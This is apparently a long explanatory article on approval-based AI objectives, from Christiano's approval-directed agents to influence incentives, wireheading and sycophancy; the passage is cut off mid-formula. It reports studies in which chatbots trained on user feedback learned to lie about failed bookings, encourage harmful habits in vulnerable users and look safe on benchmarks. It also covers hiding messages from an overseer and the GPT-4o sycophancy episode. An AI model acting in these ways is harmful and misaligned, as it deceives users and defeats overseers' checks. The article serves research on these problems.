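# Unmanipulated, Fully Informed Human Approval as a Target for AI Objectives

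## What it means to aim an AI at human approval

Unmanipulated, fully informed human approval is a proposed target for the objectives of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers would build an AI to take the actions that a person would rate highly, provided that the AI has not manipulated that person and that the person knows the relevant facts. Both conditions are needed because an AI that acts on the world can usually also influence the people who judge it. It may get better ratings by leaving things out of its reports or changing what its users care about than by doing good work. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want or what the systems ought to do.

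Approval here means a person's rating of how good an action is, all things considered, including the consequences the person expects from it. The AI's overseer is whoever gives the ratings. This is usually one person, but it can also be a group or a model that imitates people's judgements.

### Rewards, policies and horizons

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the thermostat's rule for choosing actions. In general, a policy is a function that gives each action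 a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

How much later rewards matter depends on the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps of reward that count when an action is selected or reinforced. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

over T steps, where rₜ is the reward at step t, T is the horizon, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later rewards. With T = 1 only the first term remains, and switching on a heater that takes ten minutes to warm the room would earn nothing.

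Developers can't directly measure whether a chatbot's answer is good, so they rely on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The user's prompt takes the place of the state, and the entire response counts as one action. The horizon is often a single step, though developers can treat a long conversation as many steps. RLHF now shares this stage of training with a newer method, which Lambert also covers, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. These checks make an overseer's opinion unnecessary where they exist, but they don't exist for much of what people want from an AI.

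An AI trained with a short horizon can still act with foresight if its overseer supplies it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method with a one-step horizon, in which the reward is whatever the action earns immediately plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A bookkeeping program trained this way could learn to back up its records before editing them because the overseer thinks backups are wise, even though no later crash ever affects the reward for the backup.

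### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2014) described a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not actually have to rate anything, so he could oversee many such agents while doing other things. In the simplest version, Arthur has a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Arthur asks it to predict how good Hugh would judge an action to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

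Arthur maximises his expected rating, so his choices depend on the scale Hugh uses. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Christiano recommends that Hugh mark down risky choices even when they would turn out well, and penalise a fatal crossing far more heavily than needless caution. If Hugh gave, say, 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to a detour, Arthur would take the detour.

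Christiano contrasts this design with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to produce the best outcome. Such an agent could also use approval if Hugh rated outcomes, but Hugh would then have to judge whole futures. In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano points out that such a future might span billions of years and contain societies as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Anyone fit to judge it would first have to settle most open questions about value. Judging an action requires much less. Suppose an AI must pick one of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer needs at least as much thinking time as the AI, but only has to work out which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence, not where the diamond actually is.

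He gives two main reasons for preferring the design. The first is that it locks in very little. An agent with a fixed goal may never correct a mistake in that goal, or in its rules for reasoning about probability or very large stakes. In unforeseen cases, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of, including when deciding whether to change its own design. If Arthur predicts that it could serve its users better by staying on, but Hugh would rate shutting down more highly, Arthur shuts down.

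The other is that the design seems to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker rather than an opponent pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values, and Hugh will probably notice the poor work and fix it. Christiano notes that Hugh may not notice if he approves of actions that conceal the mistake. This exception is larger than it looks, because an overseer can easily approve of concealment he doesn't recognise. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* addresses this worry. Approval is a proxy for good consequences, and the two seem especially likely to diverge at the extremes, where the top-rated action may be the one whose merits the overseer most overestimates through misunderstanding. Christiano replies that rating actions leaves less room for this than rating outcomes does, and that other AI systems can help the overseer spot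 misunderstandings. These arguments are plausible, but they make the design's safety depend on how good the overseer's help is.

### The overseer's ability as a ceiling

The design limits performance. Arthur acts only on what looks good both to Arthur and to Hugh, so the weaker of the two sets the quality of the decision. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A program that chose its moves by the predicted approval of human experts would probably not have played it. The strange move was safe to trust because Go has a perfectly specified reward. When the reward may be wrong, the overseer cannot tell whether a strategy that no human understands is a discovery or a way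 of scoring well while doing harm. Acting only on what looks good to the overseer rules out both kinds of strategy.

Christiano offers several reasons why Hugh's abilities may limit the agent less than they first appear to. Since Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, he can take far longer over them than any real supervisor could. He can have powerful computers and many assistants. He can also rate small internal steps, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and a system built from billions of well-judged small steps can be much smarter than Hugh. Finally, one approval-directed agent can help Hugh oversee its more capable successor.

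Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, does not think that iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's methods for strengthening the overseer, would work well. Byrnes still finds something worth keeping in approval-direction, but considers the ceiling a serious problem. An AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology will consider plans in terms its supervisor has never heard of, and an imitation of that supervisor inside the AI will have no useful opinion of them. Whether the ceiling is tolerable therefore depends on whether assistance can raise an overseer's understanding to the level of the plans, and neither Christiano's list nor Byrnes's example settles that.

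### Approval among other targets

Approval is one of many things an AI could aim at. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six, mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI. An AI aligned with instructions does what the person tells it to do, which can go wrong as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. An AI aligned with expressed intentions does what the person means, which avoids this problem, but people's intentions can rest on false beliefs or aim at harm. An AI aligned with revealed preferences follows the preferences that a person's behaviour shows. Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, that people choose things that hurt them, and that people adapt to deprivation by wanting less.

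Informed preferences are what the person would want the AI to do if they were rational and informed. This corrects many mistakes, but no one can directly observe such preferences. Gabriel adds, following Hume, that a fully informed person who reasons well about means can still pursue a cruel or self-destructive end. An AI could instead serve the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health, security and education. But stealing may be in someone's interest even if they have no right to steal. Gabriel's sixth target is values, meaning the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. He favours principles of this kind because they can combine a person's direction with limits that protect others, but he recognises that somebody still has to choose the principles.

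Approval does not appear on Gabriel's list. Like an expressed intention, it is a judgement that a person could state, but it is about a particular proposed action, so the overseer need not have foreseen the situation. Informed approval is the rating an overseer would give if they knew the relevant facts, including what the AI knows. It is closely related to informed preferences, and Hume's difficulty applies to it too. The definition reduces that difficulty a little, because an all-things-considered rating can take account of other people's interests and moral principle, if the overseer cares about them.

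### A bookkeeping example

Suppose an AI bookkeeping assistant for a small firm discovers that it has made an error. It can (A) report the error and fix it, (B) hide it, or (C) talk the owner out of caring about accuracy. Its developers built it to take the action that the owner rates highest on a scale from 0 to 10, but they did not specify which version of the owner gives the rating, when she gives it, or what she knows at the time.

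| Who gives the rating | A: report and repair | B: hide | C: talk her out of caring | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner at the end of the month, as she then is | 6 | 8 | 9 | C |
| The owner today, told only what the assistant chooses to say | 6 | 8 | 5 | B |
| The owner today, told everything | 8 | 1 | 0 | A |

At the end of the month, the owner rates each action after it has already affected what she knows and cares about. After A, she remembers an unwelcome message and a morning of corrections. After B, she has seen a quiet month and clean-looking books. After C, she no longer minds errors and is pleased to have stopped worrying. An objective that uses her ratings contains an influence incentive, meaning the AI can raise its score by changing its overseer.

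Asking the owner today removes C's advantage. She still cares about accuracy, so she gives a proposal to relax her standards only a 5. B now scores highest, at 8, because the assistant describes it as a month without interruptions and leaves out the error. She still wants what she wanted before, but she doesn't know about the error. Once she has all the facts, B falls to 1 and A scores highest.

The reverse case shows that fully informing someone does not undo manipulation. Suppose that at the end of the month, after the assistant has carried out C, the owner learns everything, including the error, the talk, and the purpose of the talk. She may well stand by her 9, because she no longer cares about the thing that would make those facts count against the assistant. An owner who meets only one of the two conditions can therefore still approve of the wrong action. The conditions are less distinct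 than the table suggests, since many people would also call a deliberately selective report manipulation. But they still require different fixes, since the first involves giving the judge facts and the second involves keeping the AI from changing what the judge wants.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use "cognitive state" to mean everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They treat scoring by the person's initial state and scoring by the final state as two different objectives, and they argue that the formal structure of a problem may not reveal which is right. In the bookkeeping case, for example, suppose C were an honest conversation in which the owner came to see that chasing every last penny was ruining her evenings. The month-end ratings could stay exactly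 as they are, but many people would now prefer to score by her final state.

### What "idealised" adds

The owner in the bottom row knows everything relevant, but she may be tired, or so relieved by the assistant's candour that she doesn't ask whether last year's accounts contain the same error. Idealised approval is the approval she would give under specified better conditions, which can include clear reasoning and time to reflect as well as full information. Philosophers have studied such idealised judges in ideal-advisor theories, which concern what a fully informed, rational version of a person would want the actual person to want.

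Christiano's question to Hugh is already a mild idealisation, since it assumes that he understands the situation and has a few hours to think. Christiano is wary of idealising much further in one step. A person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation, and the AI would then act on the judgment of someone the actual person might not recognise. This is unlikely to happen in a few hours under normal conditions, but many of Hugh's mistakes would also remain. Christiano prefers to strengthen the overseer gradually, so that each change is small enough to predict and people can make it with help from the assistants they already have.

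## How an AI scored on approval comes to change the people who give it

The bookkeeping assistant had an influence incentive because it could raise its score by talking the firm's owner out of caring about accuracy. Many existing systems have the same kind of objective, including ones that learn from clicks, sales or the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer.

### The path from action to rating

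Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find such incentives with a causal influence diagram. This is a drawing with a node for the AI's decision, a node for its utility (the score it maximises) and nodes for whatever else matters. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and maximises clicks. Here is the central part of that diagram, with its counterpart for approval underneath:

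```
posts  → user's opinions → clicks     and    posts  → clicks
action → cognitive state → rating     and    action → rating
```

The designers want the system to gain clicks through the direct arrow on the right, by finding posts that suit the user as she is. But it can also gain clicks by changing her opinions. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong feelings may bring in more clicks.

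They call this an instrumental control incentive. An AI has such an incentive on a variable X if the effect of its decision on X matters to its score, apart from everything else the decision does. To test for it, keep the AI's best decision in place, but give X the value X′ that it would have had under some other decision. Call the resulting utility U′. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

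E[U′] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations take as given what the AI observes when it decides. Suppose the best batch of posts is an inflammatory one that gets 50 clicks. If the user had seen the same batch while holding the opinions that a batch of recipes would have left her with, she would have clicked only 30 times. The change in her opinions accounts for the other 20 clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

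Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the utility. The user's original opinions, for instance, also affect her clicks, and the system would gain if it could set them. The diagram allows no incentive to do so, because no path leads from the posts the system shows to the opinions she already held. Even where a path exists, the incentive may be absent given the actual numbers, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it is.

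The definition also leaves out side effects. If the posts that get the most clicks also make people gloomier, but gloom doesn't affect clicks, the system will make people gloomier without having an incentive to do so. Removing every incentive to influence people would therefore not remove all influence on them.

### Two wireheading problems

Wireheading means getting reward by tampering with its source. The word comes from experiments in which animals stimulated the reward centres of their own brains through electrodes. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Abram Demski, 2018) distinguishes an easy version of the problem from a hard one.

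The easy problem concerns an AI that can edit its own utility function. A standard reinforcement learner picks the action that it predicts will bring the most reward. Suppose a cleaning robot can rewrite its scoring program to return the maximum score however dirty the floor is. The robot correctly predicts a high score for doing this, so it rewrites the program and leaves the floor dirty. The solution is to score each plan with the current program. That program counts clean floors, and rewriting it cleans nothing, so the plan to rewrite it gets a low score. Demski calls an AI built this way an observation-utility agent. Developers could instead punish tampering, but they would have to anticipate every method, while the AI keeps getting better at finding new ones.

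The hard problem arises when the score depends on a person's judgement. The AI then has to measure how much the person likes a plan. If it measures how much the person will end up liking the plan, deceiving or changing the person raises the score, and protecting the AI's own code doesn't prevent this. Demski presents Christiano's approval-directed agent as an attempt to reuse the earlier solution, using the person's judgement of each action in place of the current program.

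An AI that learns its standard from people's labels might also learn to predict the labels rather than recognise what they were meant to describe. Demski gives the example of a system trained on many scenes, in which people have labelled the ones where someone successfully builds a bridge. The system might learn what building a bridge is, or it might learn "what these people labelled as building a bridge", which always fits the labels at least as well. More examples can teach it that a video of a bridge held up to its camera does not count, but no example can separate the two ideas, because nobody can label the same scene both ways. Ratings have the same problem, and wherever an action fooled the raters, "gets a high rating" fits the data better than "is a good action".

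An AI can learn to manipulate the people who rate it without wanting high ratings or planning ahead. If a chatbot produces varied answers and one happens to flatter the user, the user may rate it highly, and training then makes similar answers more likely. A system that does plan ahead and understands its overseer might also work out that manipulation raises its ratings. Alignment researchers disagree about how often training produces a system that aims at reward itself.

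### Modelling a person who changes

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process or MDP, has a single fixed reward function, which leaves no room for a person whose standards change. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. One action can change both the world and the person. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so a person may rate the same event differently at different times.

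Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence on a person by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of their cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' because it includes changes that contribute nothing to the score. It is also morally neutral, since a good teacher influences her pupils too.

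Their central example is a man called Bob and an AI that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the material puts him in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. In his natural state Bob rates exposure at −100. Once influenced, he rates it at +100. Suppose the AI maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each step as he then is, and that doing nothing while he is in his natural state earns 0. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the ratings add up as follows:

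| Step | Bob's state as he rates the exposure | Rating | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | Influenced | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | Influenced | +100 | +100 |
| 4 | Influenced | +100 | +200 |

With a horizon of one step, the AI does better to leave Bob alone. With two steps, influencing him and leaving him alone score the same. With three or more, the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, although he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have much the same objective, because each click reflects what the user thinks at that moment.

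In his natural state, Bob wants never to see the material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, but in his influenced state he wants always to see it, even if he later stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Treating Bob's mind as part of the world's state would turn the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but somebody would still have to decide which state's ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules, including scoring by the current self.

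### How the horizon changes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about scoring by the current self. In their model, a person starts in one of two cognitive states, and a particular action by the AI moves them permanently to the other. There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance. If some policy earns a higher long-run average rating after the change than any policy can earn without making it, then every optimal policy makes the change over a long enough horizon.

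The AI has an incentive to change the person because it loses points once, while the gain recurs. If the change loses 1,000 points and then brings one extra point per step, the AI makes up the loss after about 1,000 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers whenever the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar. The incentive requires only a second state in which the person is easier to please.

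A shorter horizon can therefore reduce influence in two ways. Some kinds of influence take too many steps. If talking a user into something takes ten, an AI whose training counts only five can never carry the plan through in training. Other kinds are possible within the horizon but don't bring enough reward before it ends to be worthwhile, as with Bob over one step.

But a system with a short horizon can also miss the later harm from its influence. In another of their examples, a recommender can show a user clickbait, which earns more reward at first but leaves her disillusioned with everything the system recommends. With invented numbers, suppose clickbait earns 3 on the first day and an honest headline earns 2, but a reader who has fallen for clickbait gives only 1 a day from then on. A system that maximizes one day's reward shows clickbait. Over three days, starting with clickbait earns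 5 and showing honest headlines earns 6, so a system that maximizes the three-day total shows honest headlines. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

So no horizon is safe in general. Even the one-step horizon common in chatbot training leaves room for influence, because a rater reads the whole answer before judging it. Flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission can sway the rater during that reading.

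### Why behaviour cannot show that someone was overridden

One might hope to catch an AI at this by watching the people it deals with. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why watching isn't enough. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. The person's policy is then

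π = p(R)

An observer sees only a person's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. Someone who eats chocolate every day may love chocolate and plan well, hate it and act against their own preferences, or want nothing and act out of habit.

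Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reveal what they want. Any sensible account of a person has an opposite, in which they want the reverse and plan against their own wants, and that account takes about as much code to write down. Accounts in which the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule are probably simpler still, because a realistic account has to record many quirks and biases. More data cannot fix this, because the problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

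In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to influence. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may infer from their purchases that they like the product. Suppose an AI can either leave a person alone or act on them so that they pursue some new goal. If it acts, the person may be rational throughout and really want the new goal, or they may have wanted the old goal all along and been overridden by the AI. Both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. So when the bookkeeper's client gives her contented 9 at the end of the month, neither the rating nor anything else she says or does can show whether she changed her mind or the assistant changed it for her, because all of it is behaviour.

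Uncertainty about what people want can encourage an AI to override them. Suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 10 points. The AI could instead instil a new desire that is extremely easy to satisfy. There is a 1% chance that this desire is what the person truly wants in that situation, and satisfying it would then be worth 2,000 points. Otherwise the result is worth 5. The expected value of overriding the person is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 24.95, which is more than 10, so the AI overrides them. Since the AI also picks which desire to instil, it can search for one with a high expected value. These numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann think a gain of this kind is very plausible.

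Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their actions serve that function badly. This test requires already knowing the reward function. It also counts an AI as overriding people whenever it fails to make them perfectly rational, and they concede that they cannot yet express ideas such as mental integrity. Examining a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour might help. Two poker players may make the same bet for different reasons. One works out from the cards that she will win, while the other reads her opponent's manner, expects to lose and wants to flatter him. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and lapses in everyday life. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as reasonable, which they could not have learned from observation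 alone.

### Sycophancy and human ratings

The best-studied way chatbots win approval is sycophancy, which means telling users what they already believe or want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found that all five were consistently sycophantic. In existing data where people had compared answers, an answer that matched the user's views was more likely to be preferred. People and the preference models trained to imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising answers against a preference model sometimes made them less truthful.

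These results concern the second half of the path, from cognitive state to rating. They show that a person's existing beliefs affect the score, but not that the assistants changed those beliefs. An assistant can score well by flattering people without changing what they believe.

It was also unclear how much the ratings contributed to sycophancy, because some early tests had found it in models trained only to predict text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it at every available stage of training, in 13 saved versions of open models from five lineages, and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent before the later stages of training and present in every model that had gone through them. When the objection named an alternative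 answer, most of these models dropped firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so they were not deferring only when unsure. These results fit the view that training on approval teaches models to give way, but do not prove it, because the later stages also include training on example answers, which involves no ratings.

Similar answers can also have different causes inside a model. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the three modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from its fourteenth layer onward. Researchers can therefore look beyond behaviour, at least in language models, which Armstrong and Mindermann could only suggest doing for people.

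Such tests rarely measure the effect on the user. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the methods in use and found that the research did not evaluate how people perceive the answers. A model's score on a sycophancy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether it leaves people misled, flattered or annoyed.

### Training on simulated users

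Researchers studying what happens when an AI is trained on user approval have mostly simulated the users with other language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the chatbot and gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. Their feedback covered only one or two turns of conversation at a time. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

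They built four settings, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for habits such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip so that the user would give up on it.
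- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

The advice on smoking is the closest match to Bob. The simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the chatbot gained by changing their behavior. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

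In the therapy setting, they then made most of the users sensible, so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to give the vulnerable 2% harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. The effect did not depend on describing anyone as gullible. The objective rewards treating the groups differently because the highest total comes from giving each group what it approves of.

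Because the harm fell on so few users, standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. In the 2% case, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to screen out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. But in the booking setting, the resulting chatbot no longer lied that bookings had succeeded but steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

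Williams and colleagues also let some trained models write private reasoning before answering. In it, the models almost always justified the harmful answer by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The team calls this motivated reasoning but cautions that such text may not reflect how the model really reached its answer.

The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. It does show that a model can learn the behaviour even when such users are uncommon, and without foresight or a long horizon. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over horizons of up to ten steps added little, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are somewhat safer than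 users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it and so cannot tailor its behaviour to that person.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. One method trained the models only on the winning messages. A second method, text feedback, also trained them to predict the audience's thoughts, and on average it won over more of the audience. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

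| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
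| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Competing for approval increased harm in five of the six cases, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and winning was only loosely linked to misleading people. Qwen misrepresented more products but gained almost nothing in sales, and Llama won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation.

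These experiments used small models and simple training methods. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

### Evidence from real people

El and Zou tested one of their results on human participants. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one by Llama after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. So what a model learns from simulated approval can also persuade real people, though the test did not show whether the misleading claims caused their preference.

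There is also good evidence that conversation with an AI can change what people think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites several studies. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given basic facts about the person it was talking to, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This last result is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and most people would welcome it. These studies concern the first half of the path, from action to cognitive state. They don't show that training on approval leads an AI to use this ability.

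An assistant may slow changes in its users' values even if it never tries to persuade them of anything new. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which every person has an assistant. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate of the user's values a fraction λ of the way towards their current values, and its influence pulls the user's values a fraction α of the way towards that slightly outdated estimate. The values that would suit the user's circumstances keep drifting, and the user learns from experience. If the drift is steady, and chance and the influence of other people are ignored, the equations imply that the user's values lag behind the ones that would suit them by an amount proportional to 1 + α/λ. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the lag is three times what it would be without the assistant. The user may not notice, because people in the model use an assistant more when it agrees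 with them, and the assistant's estimate lags along with the user's values. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing real users, but it shows how approval could stay high while an assistant harms its user.

The clearest real case of approval training going wrong is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and other features. After the update, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode,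 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had looked good separately but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company thought they had probably amplified the problem, though it did not isolate their effect from that of the other changes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted another part of the explanation, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the clickbait example, too, people give the first rating before the harm occurs.

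The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of users on the old model. Some expert testers had said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users. Because it had used approval both to train the model and to judge the result, an answer that won undeserved approval could pass both times. OpenAI has since committed to holding back a model whose behaviour worries its testers, even when users react well.

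## What the judge has to know

Like the owner who never heard about the bookkeeping error, an overseer can approve of the wrong action even though nobody has changed what the overseer wants. Overseers can only judge by what they know, and an AI often knows more about its own actions than they do.

### The informed oversight problem

To judge an AI's action, an overseer must be able to learn what the AI knows about it. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. His case for rating actions instead of outcomes depends on solving it, since the overseer has to weigh everything relevant that the AI knows. In one of his examples, an agent defends a computer system and earns a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. If it lets in an attacker who leaves no visible trace, it still earns the reward. Giving the overseer all the data that the agent sees may not help, because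 the agent may recognise an attack in data that mean nothing to the overseer.

Making the overseer smarter than the agent doesn't remove the difficulty. An online contributor, jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, gave a formal version in which an overseer B rewards a weaker agent A. Let U(y) be how good A's output y really is by B's standards, and B(y) the reward that B gives it. Maximising the reward amounts to doing good work if, for every output y that A could produce,

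E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)]

where E_A is the expected value given everything A knows. B can make many mistakes and still meet this condition, provided that A can't predict which way they will go. Once A can foresee that B will overrate some output, A gains by producing it.

B may fail the condition because, while producing y, A can think of things that B never thinks of. Suppose B wants part of a solution to a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few rows. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of B's solutions won't match A's rows, so B can't tell whether those rows belong to any full solution. Or suppose B wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. B can't detect the messages, so B has to score all cat pictures alike, and A has no reason to leave the messages out.

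In the Sudoku case, A can settle the matter by showing the rest of its solution. A can't do the same with the cat picture, because no single fact proves that an image contains no message. Asking an AI to disclose its evidence therefore works better when good work comes with a proof than when the overseer needs to know that something is absent. jessicat also considers letting B inspect A's thinking. That could cover both cases, but B would have to understand how A's mind works.

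### What training learns from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves what kinds of behaviour can result when people rate an AI without seeing everything it did. In its model, an evaluator compares two runs of an AI but sees only part of each, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and usually prefers the run with the higher expected return (total reward). The evaluator sometimes picks the other run by chance, but less often when the difference in expected return is large.

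Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it assigns each run s the return

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

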